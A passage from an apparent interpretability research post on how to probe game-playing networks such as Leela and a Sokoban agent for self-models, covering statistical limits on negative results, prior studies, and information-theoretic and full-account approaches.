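$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45$$

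After five negative results, up to 45% of such networks could still have a self-model. If the probes detect only 80% of self-models, the limit rises to 56%. Even with perfect probes, the researcher would need negative results from 59 networks to lower the limit to 5%, however many positions they tested on each. The limit would still apply only to networks trained in the same way.

### Which steps researchers have carried out

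Nobody appears to have carried out the whole protocol on a game-playing network, but several studies contain parts of it. Lovering and colleagues used control labels for their probes on Hex. Bush and colleagues labelled Sokoban boards by what their own agent later did and compared their probes with the raw board. Sandmann and colleagues collected thousands of positions where Leela's current move differs from the best one, but their filter removed those where Leela would make a mistake later in the line. Jenner and colleagues tried a simple form of erasure by subtracting a probe's direction from Leela's activations, but the result was inconclusive.

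All these experiments concerned concepts or moves. None of them tested for self-knowledge by comparing a network's own activations with those of an equally strong rival, deliberately built a self-model into a network, or set an upper limit on how large a self-model the probes could have missed.

### Closing the input or explaining every part

Two other kinds of evidence could support a stronger negative conclusion. One is showing that the information can't reach the network. Suppose an operator tosses a coin after each game to decide whether to switch Leela off. The toss $z$ has no effect on the board $x$, so $I(x;z) = 0$, and the data-processing inequality gives $I(h;z) = 0$ for Leela's activations $h$. We therefore know without running an experiment that no probe could predict the toss from the activations better than chance. This would no longer follow if the operator tossed the coin before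 the game and chose a different opening after heads, because the board would then carry information about the toss.

This argument works well for changing facts outside the game. It doesn't rule out a fixed belief that the network acquired in training, so the researcher would also have to check what the training data contained. Leela was trained on chess positions, search results and the outcomes of games, none of which describe a program or its operators. But these data do reflect the strengths and weaknesses of networks like Leela, so the argument can't rule out a representation of Leela's policy or limits.

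The other approach is to account for every part of the network and show that none is a self-model. The Sokoban agent is the most promising case, but 21 of its 96 memory channels still have no label. The memory test in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* grouped these 21 channels with 16 others, so it doesn't show how much the unlabelled ones matter to the agent's play.

The labels are incomplete too. For the box channels, predicted and real activity have an average correlation of 66%, which accounts for only about 44% of the variation. The rest could be noise, a more complicated record of the plan, or something else. Researchers could test whether the labels are complete enough by replacing every channel's activity with what its label predicts. If the agent still made the same moves, it wouldn't need anything the labels leave out.

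Full accounts of larger networks are much further off. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. It changed direction partly because safety problems are urgent and partly because complete accounts have proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

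Even a partial account can make probing more effective. In the Sokoban agent, researchers could focus on the 21 unlabelled channels and the unexplained activity in the others. They could test whether adding either to the visible plan makes it easier to predict that the plan is unfinished or that the next push will be a mistake.
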